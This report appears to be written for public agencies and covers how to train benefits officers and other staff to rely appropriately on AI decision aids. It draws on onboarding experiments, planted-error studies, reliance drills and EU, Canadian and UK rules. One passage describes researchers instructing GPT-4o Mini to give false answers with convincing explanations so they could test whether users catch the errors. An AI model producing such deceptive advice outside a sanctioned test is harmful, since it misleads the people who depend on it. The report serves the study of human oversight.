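Simulated learners had done far better. In an image-sorting task, four well-chosen cases raised their accuracy from 91.0 to 96.3 percent. They learned exactly the intended lesson from every case and always applied it, which real officers won't do.

### Giving people the rule

Half the workers had written the wrong rule, so a natural next step was to supply the right one. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a program to find groups of cases where people relied on an AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in words.

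A language model's first description of a group is often too loose. In one example, the group consisted of photographs of empty highways at night, but the description didn't mention the absence of cars. The program therefore looked for photographs outside the group that fitted the description, such as a busy city street at night, and photographs inside the group that fitted it badly. It gave these to the language model and asked for a better description. After two rounds, the description mentioned clear, uncongested highways.

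Everyone in the experiments first read a card that described the AI and stated how accurate it was and how accurate people were without it. Those who received training, which the researchers call onboarding, then decided a case from each group and learned whether they and the AI were right. Next they saw a description of the group, more examples from it, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI were on cases in that group. At the end, they repeated the cases they had got wrong.

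The researchers tested this on two tasks, with about 50 people recruited online in each condition. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which also gave a short explanation. While they worked, some also saw on-screen recommendations to use or ignore the AI.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
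|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Onboarding and on-screen recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| On-screen recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic-light task by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), above that of either the person or the AI alone. It made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was much better than people at that task, and because its explanations often indicated uncertainty, so people already had a warning. Agencies might expect such a course to help more where staff and the system are about equally good but make different mistakes.

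The evidence that the descriptions caused the gain is weaker. Other participants decided cases and got feedback but no descriptions. Their cases came from groups that a different program had found. They scored 80.4 percent on traffic lights, which was not significantly better than people without onboarding but only 2.2 points below people who took the full course, a gap that could easily be chance. Practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

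### Whether careful selection matters

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) found no advantage in selecting examples carefully. They taught people to spot fake hotel reviews, a task Schemmer and colleagues also used to test the reliance ratios. They randomly assigned 480 people to one of five tutorials or to no training. Three tutorials used ten past reviews, chosen at random or by one of two algorithms. The fourth gave written guidelines, for example that fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. The fifth combined guidelines with selected reviews.

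Learners judged each past review before seeing the right answer, the model's prediction and highlights on the words that had influenced it most. After the tutorials, they judged 20 new reviews without help and were right about 60 percent of the time. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen reviews led to clearly higher accuracy than no training. The selected reviews did no better than the random ones.

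Almost three-quarters of those who took a tutorial found it useful. The combined tutorial was the most popular, with 90 percent approval, while people rated the random reviews significantly less useful. Choosing a course by these ratings would have meant dropping one of the two that clearly worked.

The model had classified all ten tutorial reviews correctly, so nobody could learn from them when the model errs. The reviews came from its training data, on which it was unusually accurate. An agency that picks teaching cases from its system's training data could likewise give staff too good an impression of the system. The council should use claims that were not used to train its system.

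People could learn how the model classified reviews, including its quirks. The model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, because people who invent a stay in a Chicago hotel tend to name the city instead of particular places. In a smaller study with 16 students, Lai and colleagues found that all 12 who had seen selected reviews were confused about why certain words were highlighted, and made up their own reasons. Learners who memorise "Chicago" without knowing the real reason will repeat the model's mistake when the word appears in a review of a New York hotel, where it means something different. Trainers who ask officers to explain a case to themselves should therefore check the explanations.

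### Learning from an AI's reading of a case

Trainers can also use a system's output to teach the task itself. He and colleagues did this with medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China who were new to reading scans. After a one-hour lecture, 336 trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real lung scans. In half the workshops, an AI system outlined the suspicious spot on each scan, estimated the likelihood of cancer and listed measurements such as the spot's volume. The trainees then judged 30 new scans, and half of those from each kind of workshop had the system's help. The system was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

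| | Judging scans alone | Judging scans with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without the AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Workshop with the AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The AI workshop helped trainees whether or not they had the system afterwards. However, even the best group scored slightly below the system alone, at 83.3 percent.

The AI workshop made trainees better at accepting the AI's right answers, but not at rejecting its wrong ones. Among trainees who had the AI's help, those from the AI workshop rejected 15.5 percent of its right answers, compared with 22.8 percent for those from the ordinary workshop. The two groups rejected its wrong answers at similar rates, 65.5 and 66.7 percent respectively. This isn't surprising, because the AI workshop used worked examples about cancer, not about the system's weaknesses.

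He and colleagues also report that AI-trained trainees caught more of the system's errors, 81.2 against 70.5 percent, if the system counts as predicting cancer only when it puts the probability at 95 percent or higher. This is weak evidence. Judging by the number of decisions analysed, the stricter definition raises the system's errors from 5 scans to 13. Most of these 13 must be cancers that the system rated as more likely than not. A trainee who called such a scan cancerous would count as rejecting the system's advice, even though the estimate on her screen also favoured cancer.

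Training everyone on the same cases may also lead them to make the same mistakes. If trainees who worked alone after the AI workshop had voted in groups of three, the groups would have been right on 73.3 percent of scans, compared with 79.7 percent if their errors had been independent. That gap was slightly larger than for trainees who never had the AI. In a benefits office, a supervisor who learned from the same cases as her officers might be less likely to notice their errors.

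In a second experiment with 240 trainees, some used the system for their first 15 scans and then worked without it. They were right on 87.7 percent of the next 15 scans, compared with 77.8 percent for trainees who had never used the system. So people can learn from a system while working with it, at least when they can see the whole scan and have a reason to try hard, which here was a cash prize for the best performers. The trainees were all novices, and experienced staff might gain less.

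### Lessons that make people too cautious

A course built around a system's mistakes could put staff off using it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) studied 60 people in a fast-paced surveillance exercise with an AI partner. Beforehand, some read documentation about the AI, some practised with it, and some had no preparation. The most valuable information included the AI's strengths and weaknesses compared with the person's, and the program selects teaching cases using the same comparison. People who read the documentation adopted good team strategies fastest, but became too cautious to reach high scores. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and time to explore.

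*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) showed 577 people a tool that made errors on 10, 30 or 50 percent of tasks. The more errors people saw, the less willing they were to pay to use it. That is sensible if the errors they saw are typical of the tool's performance. But an officer who always follows the council's model would see it fail in both teaching cases, although it is right on 80 of the 100 claims.

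She might correct this impression at work if she learned how her claims turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were told the right answer after each round learned within a few rounds to match their reliance on a language model to its accuracy. The paper notes that such feedback is often rare or late outside the laboratory. An officer could therefore form a false impression from a few unrepresentative cases and keep it for years. The council could reduce the risk by telling her the model's overall accuracy and adding a few salaried claims that the model gets right.

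### When the council updates the model

Mozannar and colleagues kept their AI fixed and pointed out that people's understanding has to change whenever the system does. An update can make officers' decisions worse even if it improves the model.

Suppose the council retrains its model with better data on self-employment. Its errors on self-employed claims fall from 10 to 2, while its errors on recent movers rise from 1 to 3. Overall, it now gets 86 claims right instead of 80. The officer still follows her old rule, so she ignores the mark on self-employed claims and makes 5 errors there. She makes 4 on shared custody, 2 on salaried claims and 3 on recent movers. Her errors rise from 12 to 14, so her accuracy falls from 88 to 86 percent, the same as the model's alone. If she went back to following the model on self-employed claims, she would make 11 errors.

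A 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues describes this as a trade-off between a system's performance and its compatibility with its users. A supplier that reports only the model's accuracy would present this update as a clear success.

The council should repeat the four-group count after each update, before officers see the new marks. If the best choice for a group has changed, officers need a new teaching case and need to be told explicitly that the old rule no longer holds. A trainer can look through the rules officers wrote in training to find who wrote one about self-employed tenants, for example. Frequent updates would make this expensive, and officers who have had to unlearn several rules may stop taking new ones seriously.

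### When the errors have no common feature

Selected cases, like similar past claims on a screen, can help only if the model's errors cluster. Suppose the model still made 20 errors but spread them evenly, with 10 among the salaried claims, 4 among the self-employed, and 3 each among shared custody and recent movers. It would make fewer errors than the officer in every group. The program would find no useful teaching case for an officer who always follows the model, because any lesson about overriding the model would add errors. If the council taught her the self-employed case anyway, her errors would rise from 20 to 21.

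Errors can also cluster in ways that are hard to find or put into words. Mozannar and colleagues tested their 2023 program on data in which they had planted groups where a simulated AI or person was unreliable. The groups it found scored between 0.02 and 0.17 for how well they matched the planted ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. Three rival methods scored no higher than 0.11. The program's groups still helped people find traffic lights, so a group may be useful without being the true one. But trainers should check a neat description of the model's weakness on claims that the program didn't use, because it may be wrong.

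If the council can find a group but not describe it, it could leave the rule in the software and show a warning on the affected claims. The 2023 experiments give little support for this. On traffic lights, recommendations alone brought no statistically clear gain, and adding them to onboarding didn't help. On the multiple-choice questions, people who saw only the recommendations took six seconds longer per question than people without them and were about 5 points less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be chance. Officers also wouldn't know what to check if the warning came without an explanation. For such claims, the council might do better to hide the model's marks until it has fixed the model.

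## Practising decisions through scenario walkthroughs

A scenario walkthrough is guided practice on a simulated case, from first reading to recorded decision. An officer who has learned that the model often wrongly marks self-employed tenants still needs to practise opening the right document, working out what it shows, recording why she disagreed and telling the tenant. In a demonstration, she only watches the trainer work through the case, and with a teaching case, she only decides the claim and sees the answer. A quiz can check whether she knows that the model can't read letters, but not whether she would open a letter with 30 claims waiting. In a walkthrough, she might decide correctly and still have something to learn, perhaps because she found the key document by luck or left a note that no colleague could follow.

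### One claim from first reading to explanation

Suppose the trainer invents a claim from a man who repairs boats. The officer first reads his application form with the model's mark hidden. He has declared an average profit of £1,100 a month. Nothing looks wrong to her, so she records "no error, fairly sure". This lets her practise forming her own view before she sees the mark, and gives the trainer a first judgement to compare with her final decision.

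The trainer then reveals that the model has flagged the claim as containing an error, mostly because the man's earnings vary so much. Before opening anything else, the officer writes down what would show that the flag is right, such as income missing from the form. This trains her to look for specific evidence instead of accepting the flag as a finding.

Next she checks the file. The man's accounts for August, September and October show profits of £1,900, £1,900 and £300, an average of £1,367 a month. That is more than he declared, and an officer in a hurry could stop there and conclude that the model had caught him. But the file also holds a scanned letter from his accountant, which the model can't read. According to the letter, he earns £1,900 a month from April to September and £300 a month for the rest of the year:

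(6 × £1,900 + 6 × £300) ÷ 12 = £1,100

The letter matches the three months of accounts. At this step, the officer practises looking for facts the model lacks and checking them against the rest of the file before relying on them.

The officer overrides the mark, approves the claim and writes her reasons. "Seasonal worker, mark ignored" would be a poor note because it would fit any seasonal worker, including one who had left income off the form. A better note, which a colleague could check, would be "Accountant's letter gives £13,200 for the year, or £1,100 a month. Accounts for August to October agree. Model can't read the letter." If she can't name a particular fact, she may notice that she has no good reason to override.

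Writing down reasons may also make it easier to disagree with a system. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a design study with social-service practitioners, one participant pointed out that it would eventually become clear when a worker had gone against the tool's recommendation. An officer who worries about this might accept a wrong mark to protect herself. She would probably worry less if she had practised writing a note she could defend.

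Finally, she explains the decision to the claimant, played by the trainer. He wants to know why his payment is late and whether the computer has marked him as a cheat. She has to tell him in plain words that the council's software picked out his claim because his earnings vary, and that she read his accountant's letter and found his form was right. This trains her to give reasons that the person affected can understand and challenge. A real claimant might reply that the letter is out of date, so she also has to listen for facts that could change her decision.

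The trainer then changes one fact and keeps everything else the same, including the mark. The accounts now show a profit of £900 for October instead of £300, so the letter no longer matches them. If he earns £900 a month all winter, his average is £1,400 and the figure on his form is £300 a month too low. The officer should ask him about the winter work before approving anything. If she overrides the mark again without asking, she has probably learned to trust seasonal workers or accountants' letters rather than to compare the letter with the accounts.

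In another version, the trainer could change an irrelevant fact, such as making the man a surfing instructor with the same earnings. Without such a version, officers may conclude that any changed fact should change the decision.

### Instruction before practice and discussion after it

Officers may need more than a set of such claims to practise on. Heijltjes, Van Gog and Paas (2014), in *Improving students' critical thinking*, compared five groups of students and found that practice alone wasn't enough. One group received only implicit instruction, meaning that nobody spelled out the principles, and another received implicit instruction and practice. The other three also received explicit instruction, and two of those groups got prompts while they practised, in one case to explain their reasoning to themselves.

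The three groups with explicit instruction and practice did better than the other two, and the prompts didn't improve results further. No group had explicit instruction without practice, so the experiment can't show how much the practice contributed. It does suggest that, before the first walkthrough, the council should explain what the model predicts and which documents it can't read. It also casts some doubt on whether officers will learn much from writing down their reasons, though the notes would still be useful to supervisors and to tenants who appeal.

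After an exercise, a group can hold an after-action review to go over what its members did and why. Muñoz (2022) discusses why such reviews might help people remember what they practised. Participants explain events to themselves and reconcile information that seemed contradictory, which may give them a more coherent picture of the task that is easier to recall. In the boat repairer's case, the officers would have to work out how three months of accounts could look too high when the form was correct. To find out whether the review helped, the council would have to test officers some time later and compare them with colleagues who had done the same exercise without a review.

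Experienced colleagues should probably take part in the discussion, because some useful knowledge isn't in any file. In the *Empowering Social Service with AI* study, one practitioner said staff knew how the local parenting workshops ran, so they could judge which would suit a client. The AI lacked this knowledge, and a new recruit may too. Another practitioner worried that junior workers would fail to recognise poor AI output. A third thought supervisors should keep reminding staff "to not be married to this assessment".

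### Practice in child-maltreatment screening

A trainer can tell benefits officers the right answer after each walkthrough, but in child protection there may be no settled answer. Kawakami and colleagues studied critical use, which means weighing a prediction against knowledge that the model lacks. In a randomised online experiment, they gave novices accelerated, low-stakes practice in screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's predictions.

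The practice led novices to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Participants' explanations of their decisions showed that the novices had learned when to rely on the AI's predictions by using written case narratives, which the model couldn't access. An officer who finds the accountant's letter similarly uses information the model lacks to judge its prediction.

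Random assignment makes it more likely that the practice caused the change. But the experiment used experienced workers' disagreements as its benchmark, so it can't show whether the novices' decisions would have been better for children. It also can't show how the novices would behave with a real family and frequent interruptions, because low stakes let people experiment in ways they can't at work.

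A trainer who adopts this measure should compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose experienced screeners disagree with the score on 25 of 100 practice referrals. A novice who disagreed with the score on 25 referrals picked at random would have the same total, but only about six of those referrals would be ones the experienced screeners also disagreed with. The trainer should also check that they disagree in the same direction, because a screener who thinks a score is too high will make the opposite decision from one who thinks it is too low.

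### Whether experienced workers are a good standard

Comparing novices with experienced workers at least takes staff's own goals into account. Trainers could instead score trainees on the outcome that the model predicts, but *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* objects that this assumes workers should learn to act as the system would. Allegheny's screeners focused on a child's immediate safety. The tool's designers meant its longer-term prediction to complement that judgement, but workers weren't sure how to combine the two.

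However, experienced staff can share bad habits, and they can also improve. *Better Together?* reports a Colorado trial in which hospital admissions fell, especially among disadvantaged groups, when teams could see the scores. The agency's surveillance of Black children fell too. Novices trained to copy how those teams decided without the scores would have learned habits that were worse for children and placed a heavier burden on Black families.

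Experienced workers are therefore better as a source of reasons than as an answer key. An agency could ask several of them to decide each practice referral separately and write down why. If they agree and cite the same facts, a novice who disagrees has probably missed something. If they disagree with each other, the trainer should discuss the referral instead of marking it. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* also proposes involving community members and agency leaders in deciding what workers should learn, which would make it harder for an office to pass on its habits without examining them.

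If experienced staff consistently override the same kind of score, the tool may need to change. That paper doesn't aim to develop full training materials for the Allegheny tool. It expects that designing exercises with the tool's users will reveal a need for fundamentally different tools.

For housing benefit, a full check of the claim should count for more than officers' experience. If every senior officer rejects the boat repairer's claim but the check shows his form was right, the trainer should teach the right answer and show the senior officers what they missed.

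### Training with deliberate errors

The model's mark on the boat repairer's claim was a mistake the real model often makes. A trainer can also plant errors, deliberately making a system fail so that people experience a failure before they meet one at work. Much of the evidence comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, particularly from simulations of industrial process control. That work is very different from a benefits office's, but the operators also had a machine giving advice and could check it if they made the effort.

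In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to rare failures of a decision aid during training. They studied complacency (checking an automated function too little) and commission errors (following a false recommendation). Participants who had experienced failures in training checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards. Commission errors were associated with high levels of complacency, though people who checked too little didn't always make them.

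The benefit of training with planted errors depends on the type of error. In a companion experiment reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated plant while doing several tasks at once. An automated system raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants met faults for which the system raised no alarm, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had met the missed faults became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors (failing to act because the system gave no warning). But they were just as complacent about the system's diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors.

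If the same holds for benefits officers, those who practise on wrongly marked claims would learn to check marked claims, but not to look for errors in claims the model had passed. The council would also need walkthroughs of wrongly passed claims, such as one where the model passes a salaried tenant's claim even though a payslip in the file shows a second job.

Planted errors also have limits. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions can't prevent it. This is compatible with the 2008 results, because people can check more often and still sometimes follow wrong advice. The review also finds that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. An officer with a long queue and a ringing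 phone is in that position, so the council might gain more from giving her time to open the letter than from a second day of training.

We know less about how long the effect of a planted error lasts. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures changed how people used it more than its reliable performance did. One memorable failure might therefore offset a lot of correct advice. But laboratory sessions can't show whether an officer who met a planted error in January still opens letters in June. Research on another skill, interviewing children, suggests that she may need reminders. Michael Lamb and colleagues improved investigators' interviews by combining a structured protocol with extensive feedback, but the investigators' performance deteriorated once the feedback stopped.

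### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose moving planted errors from the classroom into the workplace. In a reliance drill, an organisation discreetly makes an AI system's advice worse and checks whether a user follows it. Users pass if they recognise and reject the mistake. The closest existing practice is the phishing simulation, in which a company sends employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them.

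An investigator first chooses a mistake to introduce into the AI's advice, one that matters but isn't too obvious. Where speed counts as well as accuracy, a slightly wrong answer may be better than a slow correct one, so the investigator must decide how bad the advice has to be before following it counts as a failure. The investigator then assesses the risks, runs the drill, corrects any harm and helps the people who failed. Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a warning and moving on to a course if the problem continues. If many people fail, the organisation may need to change how it makes decisions, or even remove the AI.

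For the council's model, an investigator could reverse the mark on a claim. A language model can produce its own mistakes if instructed to. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to give a false answer with a short, convincing explanation, and it attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition on a question it usually answers correctly.

Planted mistakes should resemble the ones the council's model really makes. If the investigator reversed marks at random, half would fall on salaried tenants, whose payslips make a wrong mark easy to spot. The model makes most of its mistakes on claims from self-employed tenants and parents who share custody, so the investigator would do better to copy its errors from past claims.

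Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve more effectively alone. A drill doesn't directly measure this, because the officer might fail it on a claim that she would have got wrong anyway. Without the model, she gets 30 of the 100 test claims wrong. An officer who rejected every mark would pass every drill but get only 20 of the 100 claims right, compared with 80 if she accepted every mark. The council would therefore need to record first judgements where it could, and count how often officers reject correct marks.

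A single failure is also weak evidence of how careful an officer is. An officer who catches four out of five planted errors has about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of missing at least one over five drills. If the council sent officers on a course after a single failure, it would soon be sending most of its careful ones.

The 2024 paper is a proposal that illustrates the method with a hypothetical scenario, in which doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and suggests experiments that could show whether drills are worth running. The results for planted errors in process control make the idea plausible, but those researchers trained people on a simulator, where a wrong decision harmed nobody.

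### When staff expect errors

Officers who know that a session contains planted errors will look for them, so the trainer learns whether they can find errors but not whether they check for them in their ordinary work. An unannounced drill gives a more realistic picture, but Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that it is riskier. They suggest that managers schedule drills outside emergencies or let some staff suspend them. In settings such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

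Child protection drills probably belong in a training environment too. A falsely low score could leave a child in danger before anyone stopped the drill, and a falsely high one could send an investigator to a family's home. Even in housing benefit, a false mark on a live claim might delay someone's rent. The council could instead add closed claims to the queue, with the names and dates changed, so that no tenant is waiting for the decision. Officers might learn to recognise these claims, though, and work harder on them than on live claims.

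The council could also examine what officers do on ordinary claims. Suppose an officer opens the letters in 19 of 20 walkthroughs but in only 8 of 20 marked claims at work. She knows what to do, so the trainer can ask why she often doesn't do it at work. The human-factors researchers likewise treated checking as a separate behaviour that someone can observe even when the advice is correct. Examining ordinary claims requires no false marks, but staff might reasonably object to a record of every document they open, especially if managers used it to rank them.

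Expecting errors is only partly a distortion. If officers open more letters because any claim might be a drill, the drills are partly working. But this takes time and may hurt morale. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may become anxious if someone could trick them at any moment, may start rejecting good advice, or may turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend a debriefing after each drill to explain its purpose.

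### How planted errors can teach a false error rate

Trainers have a practical reason to plant many errors. If only one walkthrough in five contained a wrong mark, as at work, officers would spend most of the course agreeing with the model. But officers who see the model fail half the time in training may expect it to fail as often at work.

This could change their decisions even when they check the file properly, because evidence is often inconclusive. Suppose an undated letter is in 12 of the 20 claims that the model marks wrongly and in 16 of the 80 that it marks correctly. On those 28 claims, an officer with no other evidence should follow the mark, because she will make 12 errors if she follows it and 16 if she overrides it.

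Now suppose she trained on 100 claims, half of which the model had marked wrongly, and undated letters appeared at the same rate as before within each group, wrongly marked and correctly marked. She would have seen them in 30 wrongly marked claims and 10 correctly marked ones. She would have learned, correctly for that course, to override the model whenever she found an undated letter. At work, the same habit would lead her to make four extra errors.

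The right proportion of errors also depends on the type of claim. The model is wrong on 10 of the 20 self-employed claims, so a course in which half of those claims had wrong marks would accurately show officers how often it errs in that group. The same proportion among salaried claims, where the model is wrong on 2 out of 50, would make it look far less reliable than it is. A trainer could match the error rate within each group, or include extra errors and tell officers the real rates.

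Telling officers how accurate the model is may help, especially if they also learn how accurate they are. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which participants learned an algorithm's accuracy and received training and summary feedback from which they could judge their own skill. Comparing the two encouraged people to rely on the algorithm selectively. The council could end a course by giving each officer her own accuracy and the model's for each group of claims.

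Walkthroughs should pay particular attention to under-reliance because the officer records her own view first. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems by Cabitza and colleagues, in which failing to use good advice was more common and did more damage than following bad advice. A course made up mainly of cases where the model is wrong would make officers more likely to ignore good advice. Some walkthroughs should therefore end with the officer changing her first judgement because the model was right, and practising how to explain the change to the claimant.

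Occasional drills at work distort the apparent error rate much less, at least for a model like the council's. One planted error in every 100 claims would raise the number of wrong marks from 20 to about 21, which no officer would notice. If the model were wrong only once in 100 claims, the same drill would double its apparent error rate. Yet officers using such an accurate model would need the practice most, because they would rarely see it fail in ordinary work.

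## What governments require and what their courses teach

An agency is more likely to pay for walkthroughs and practice claims if the law requires it to train its staff. The European Union requires some training, but it loosened the general duty in July 2026 and postponed the stricter duties. The United Kingdom relies largely on advice. Several governments have started teaching their staff about AI, mostly about chatbots.

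### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on "deployers", people or organisations that use an AI system for anything other than personal purposes. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the amended text, which expressly includes public authorities in the definition. A benefits office in an EU country that uses an AI model is therefore a deployer, even if it bought the model from a supplier.

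Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied to all deployers since 2 February 2025, whatever kind of AI they use. It originally required them to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Deployers must consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

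The European Union explained that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and created extra work, especially for small ones. This argument is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements but much weaker for an office that decides who gets help with the rent, and the softer wording applies to both.

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A general webinar on chatbots would count as a measure to support literacy, but it would hardly take account of how benefits officers use a model that flags claims. The European Union has told the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, which may make the duty clearer.

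The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Under Article 26, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." Requiring competence as well as training is sensible, because an officer can complete a course and still be unable to tell a good mark from a bad one. Managers have to provide the authority and support. A trained officer who has three minutes per claim, or who needs a signature for every override, may lack both.

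Article 14 mainly covers how suppliers design high-risk systems, and the July amendments did not change it. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override the system when necessary. The 2010 review of complacency and bias concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, so awareness of it is a modest goal.

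Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Both were due to take effect for benefits systems in August 2026, but the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Public authorities have even longer for systems already in use by then. They must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if they significantly change the system's design after the new rules take effect. An office that installed a benefits model in 2026 might have about four years before Article 26 required it to put trained people in charge of oversight. Lawyers may disagree about whether retraining a model on new data is a significant design change. It can be significant for staff, because an update can make a sound rule about when to override the model harmful.

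Deployers of high-risk systems will also have to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe their arrangements for human oversight. An agency could use the logs to compare the model's marks with officers' final decisions, and could commit to this in the assessment. But Articles 4 and 26 don't require it to test whether trained staff rely on the system appropriately.

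### A binding rule in Canada

Canada requires more training for systems that could affect people more seriously. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts systems into four impact levels. The original 2019 version required no training for systems at the lowest level and only written documentation for those at the second. At the third level, staff had to complete training courses. At the highest, the courses had to recur and the department needed a way to verify that staff had completed them.

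Scaling training this way makes sense, because a wrong decision about a family's income does more harm than one about a parking permit. But a department can verify that everyone completed a course without knowing whether anyone's decisions improved.

### Advice in the United Kingdom

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published the most detailed official advice on training staff who use AI to make decisions about people. According to *Task 5*, a chapter of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, staff need appropriate training so that they can be meaningfully involved in decisions that aren't fully automated. The chapter recommends what to teach but is not legally binding.

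The ICO's advice has much in common with the research on reliance. It says trainers should cover both "decision-automation bias", which leads staff to accept too many of the AI's results, and "automation-distrust bias", which leads them to reject too many. It also says trainers should avoid describing AI as if it were human. Staff should learn to apply a result to the individual case instead of treating everyone with the same result alike. The ICO recommends teaching this with examples that show how to weigh the output against a person's circumstances, a skill close to critical use.

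The advice on a system's limits is less practical. The ICO suggests teaching staff about uncertainty, including confidence intervals and error bars, and about the different ways of measuring a model's performance. A benefits officer whose screen shows only "error" or "no error" has little use for a lesson on error bars. She would probably learn more from studying three claims by self-employed tenants that the model marked wrongly.

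The ICO also recommends using examples to show the advantages of AI, such as finding patterns that people would miss. But a course that combined these demonstrations with only abstract warnings would never show learners the system failing. The hotel-review tutorials by Lai and colleagues had the same gap.

Staff may follow a system because they fear being held responsible for going against it, and the ICO recommends making accountability explicit so that they act on good reasons. But if managers reviewed only overrides, officers could avoid scrutiny by accepting every mark. The council could also review a sample of accepted marks and ask for reasons in both cases.

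The chapter's checklist covers whether an organisation has trained its staff to do six things, including recognising the two biases and understanding the system's strengths and limits. A manager could tick all six on the last day of a course without having looked at any decisions.

The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) gives broader advice to departments and other public bodies. It sets out ten principles, including meaningful human control and having the skills to use AI. It says people should validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. It also recommends that staff take the free AI courses on Civil Service Learning, the government's training site, and that decision makers learn enough to understand the risks.

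The playbook grew out of a 2024 framework for generative AI, which produces text or images. Much of it concerns choosing, buying, building and securing AI systems, so it is more useful to someone considering buying a benefits model than to an officer checking whether the model's latest output is right. In it, the UK Government sets some requirements, for example on cyber security and on publishing information about the algorithmic tools that central departments use in decision-making, but it only recommends taking the courses.

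### Skills frameworks and mass courses

Governments have often started training before working out which skills their staff lack. For a report on social security, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, interviewed institutions that pay benefits and other public bodies. According to the OECD's *Building an AI-ready workforce*, none had analysed its need for AI skills in a structured way or had a dedicated framework for them.

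Some governments covered AI as part of a general framework for digital skills. Latvia's School of Public Administration, which trains almost 63,000 civil servants, has a framework with four levels. At the first, employees know what AI is and how they might use it in their job. At the second, they can write good prompts and critically evaluate the output. At the third, they can adapt AI to particular needs, and at the fourth, they promote its responsible use and plan for it across the institution. The school was piloting the framework in several regions and planned to use it later to assess employees and identify their training needs.

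Latvia's framework mainly describes people who use chatbots or set up AI tools. A benefits officer, by contrast, never writes a prompt for the model that marks the claims she handles. Critically evaluating output is still relevant to her, but she may need different habits from a colleague who chooses when to ask a chatbot for help, because the model marks every claim whether or not she wants it to.

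Agencies have good reasons to teach staff about chatbots. The OECD cites a survey of UK public servants in education, health, social work and the emergency services, in which 22 percent said they used generative AI at work. In a global survey, half of those who used AI at work admitted breaking their organisation's rules, for example by uploading sensitive information to public tools. A benefits office holds a lot of sensitive information, so it needs to tell staff what to keep out of a chatbot even before it has a perfect course.

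A decision system can change what staff need to learn. In Austria, the IT provider for the social security institutions introduced a tool that processed simple claims automatically. This left case workers with mostly complex claims, and they felt that their work had become harder. If the council did the same, its 100 test claims would no longer resemble the claims its officers handle. It would have to choose new teaching cases from the claims that people still decide, and remeasure the accuracy of the model and the officers on them.

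Greece has trained people on a much larger scale. Its interior ministry counted 35,839 completed participations in AI training in 2024 and 2025, according to the newspaper Ta Nea. The training consisted of 77 webinars about using AI tools in everyday office work, streamed live on YouTube. Each drew about 1,130 people on average.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Seventy-seven webinars with 1,130 people each would make about 87,000 attendances, more than twice the number of completed participations. Perhaps many people watched without completing the course, or the ministry counted the two differently. The number of participations may also exceed the number of employees who took part, because one employee may have attended several webinars.

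According to Ta Nea, the ministry also reported that 89.3 percent of participants were satisfied with the programme overall and 90.6 percent with how easy it was to understand. It said 85.65 percent recognised that the tools were useful in their daily work, and 94.2 percent said they intended to apply their new skills.

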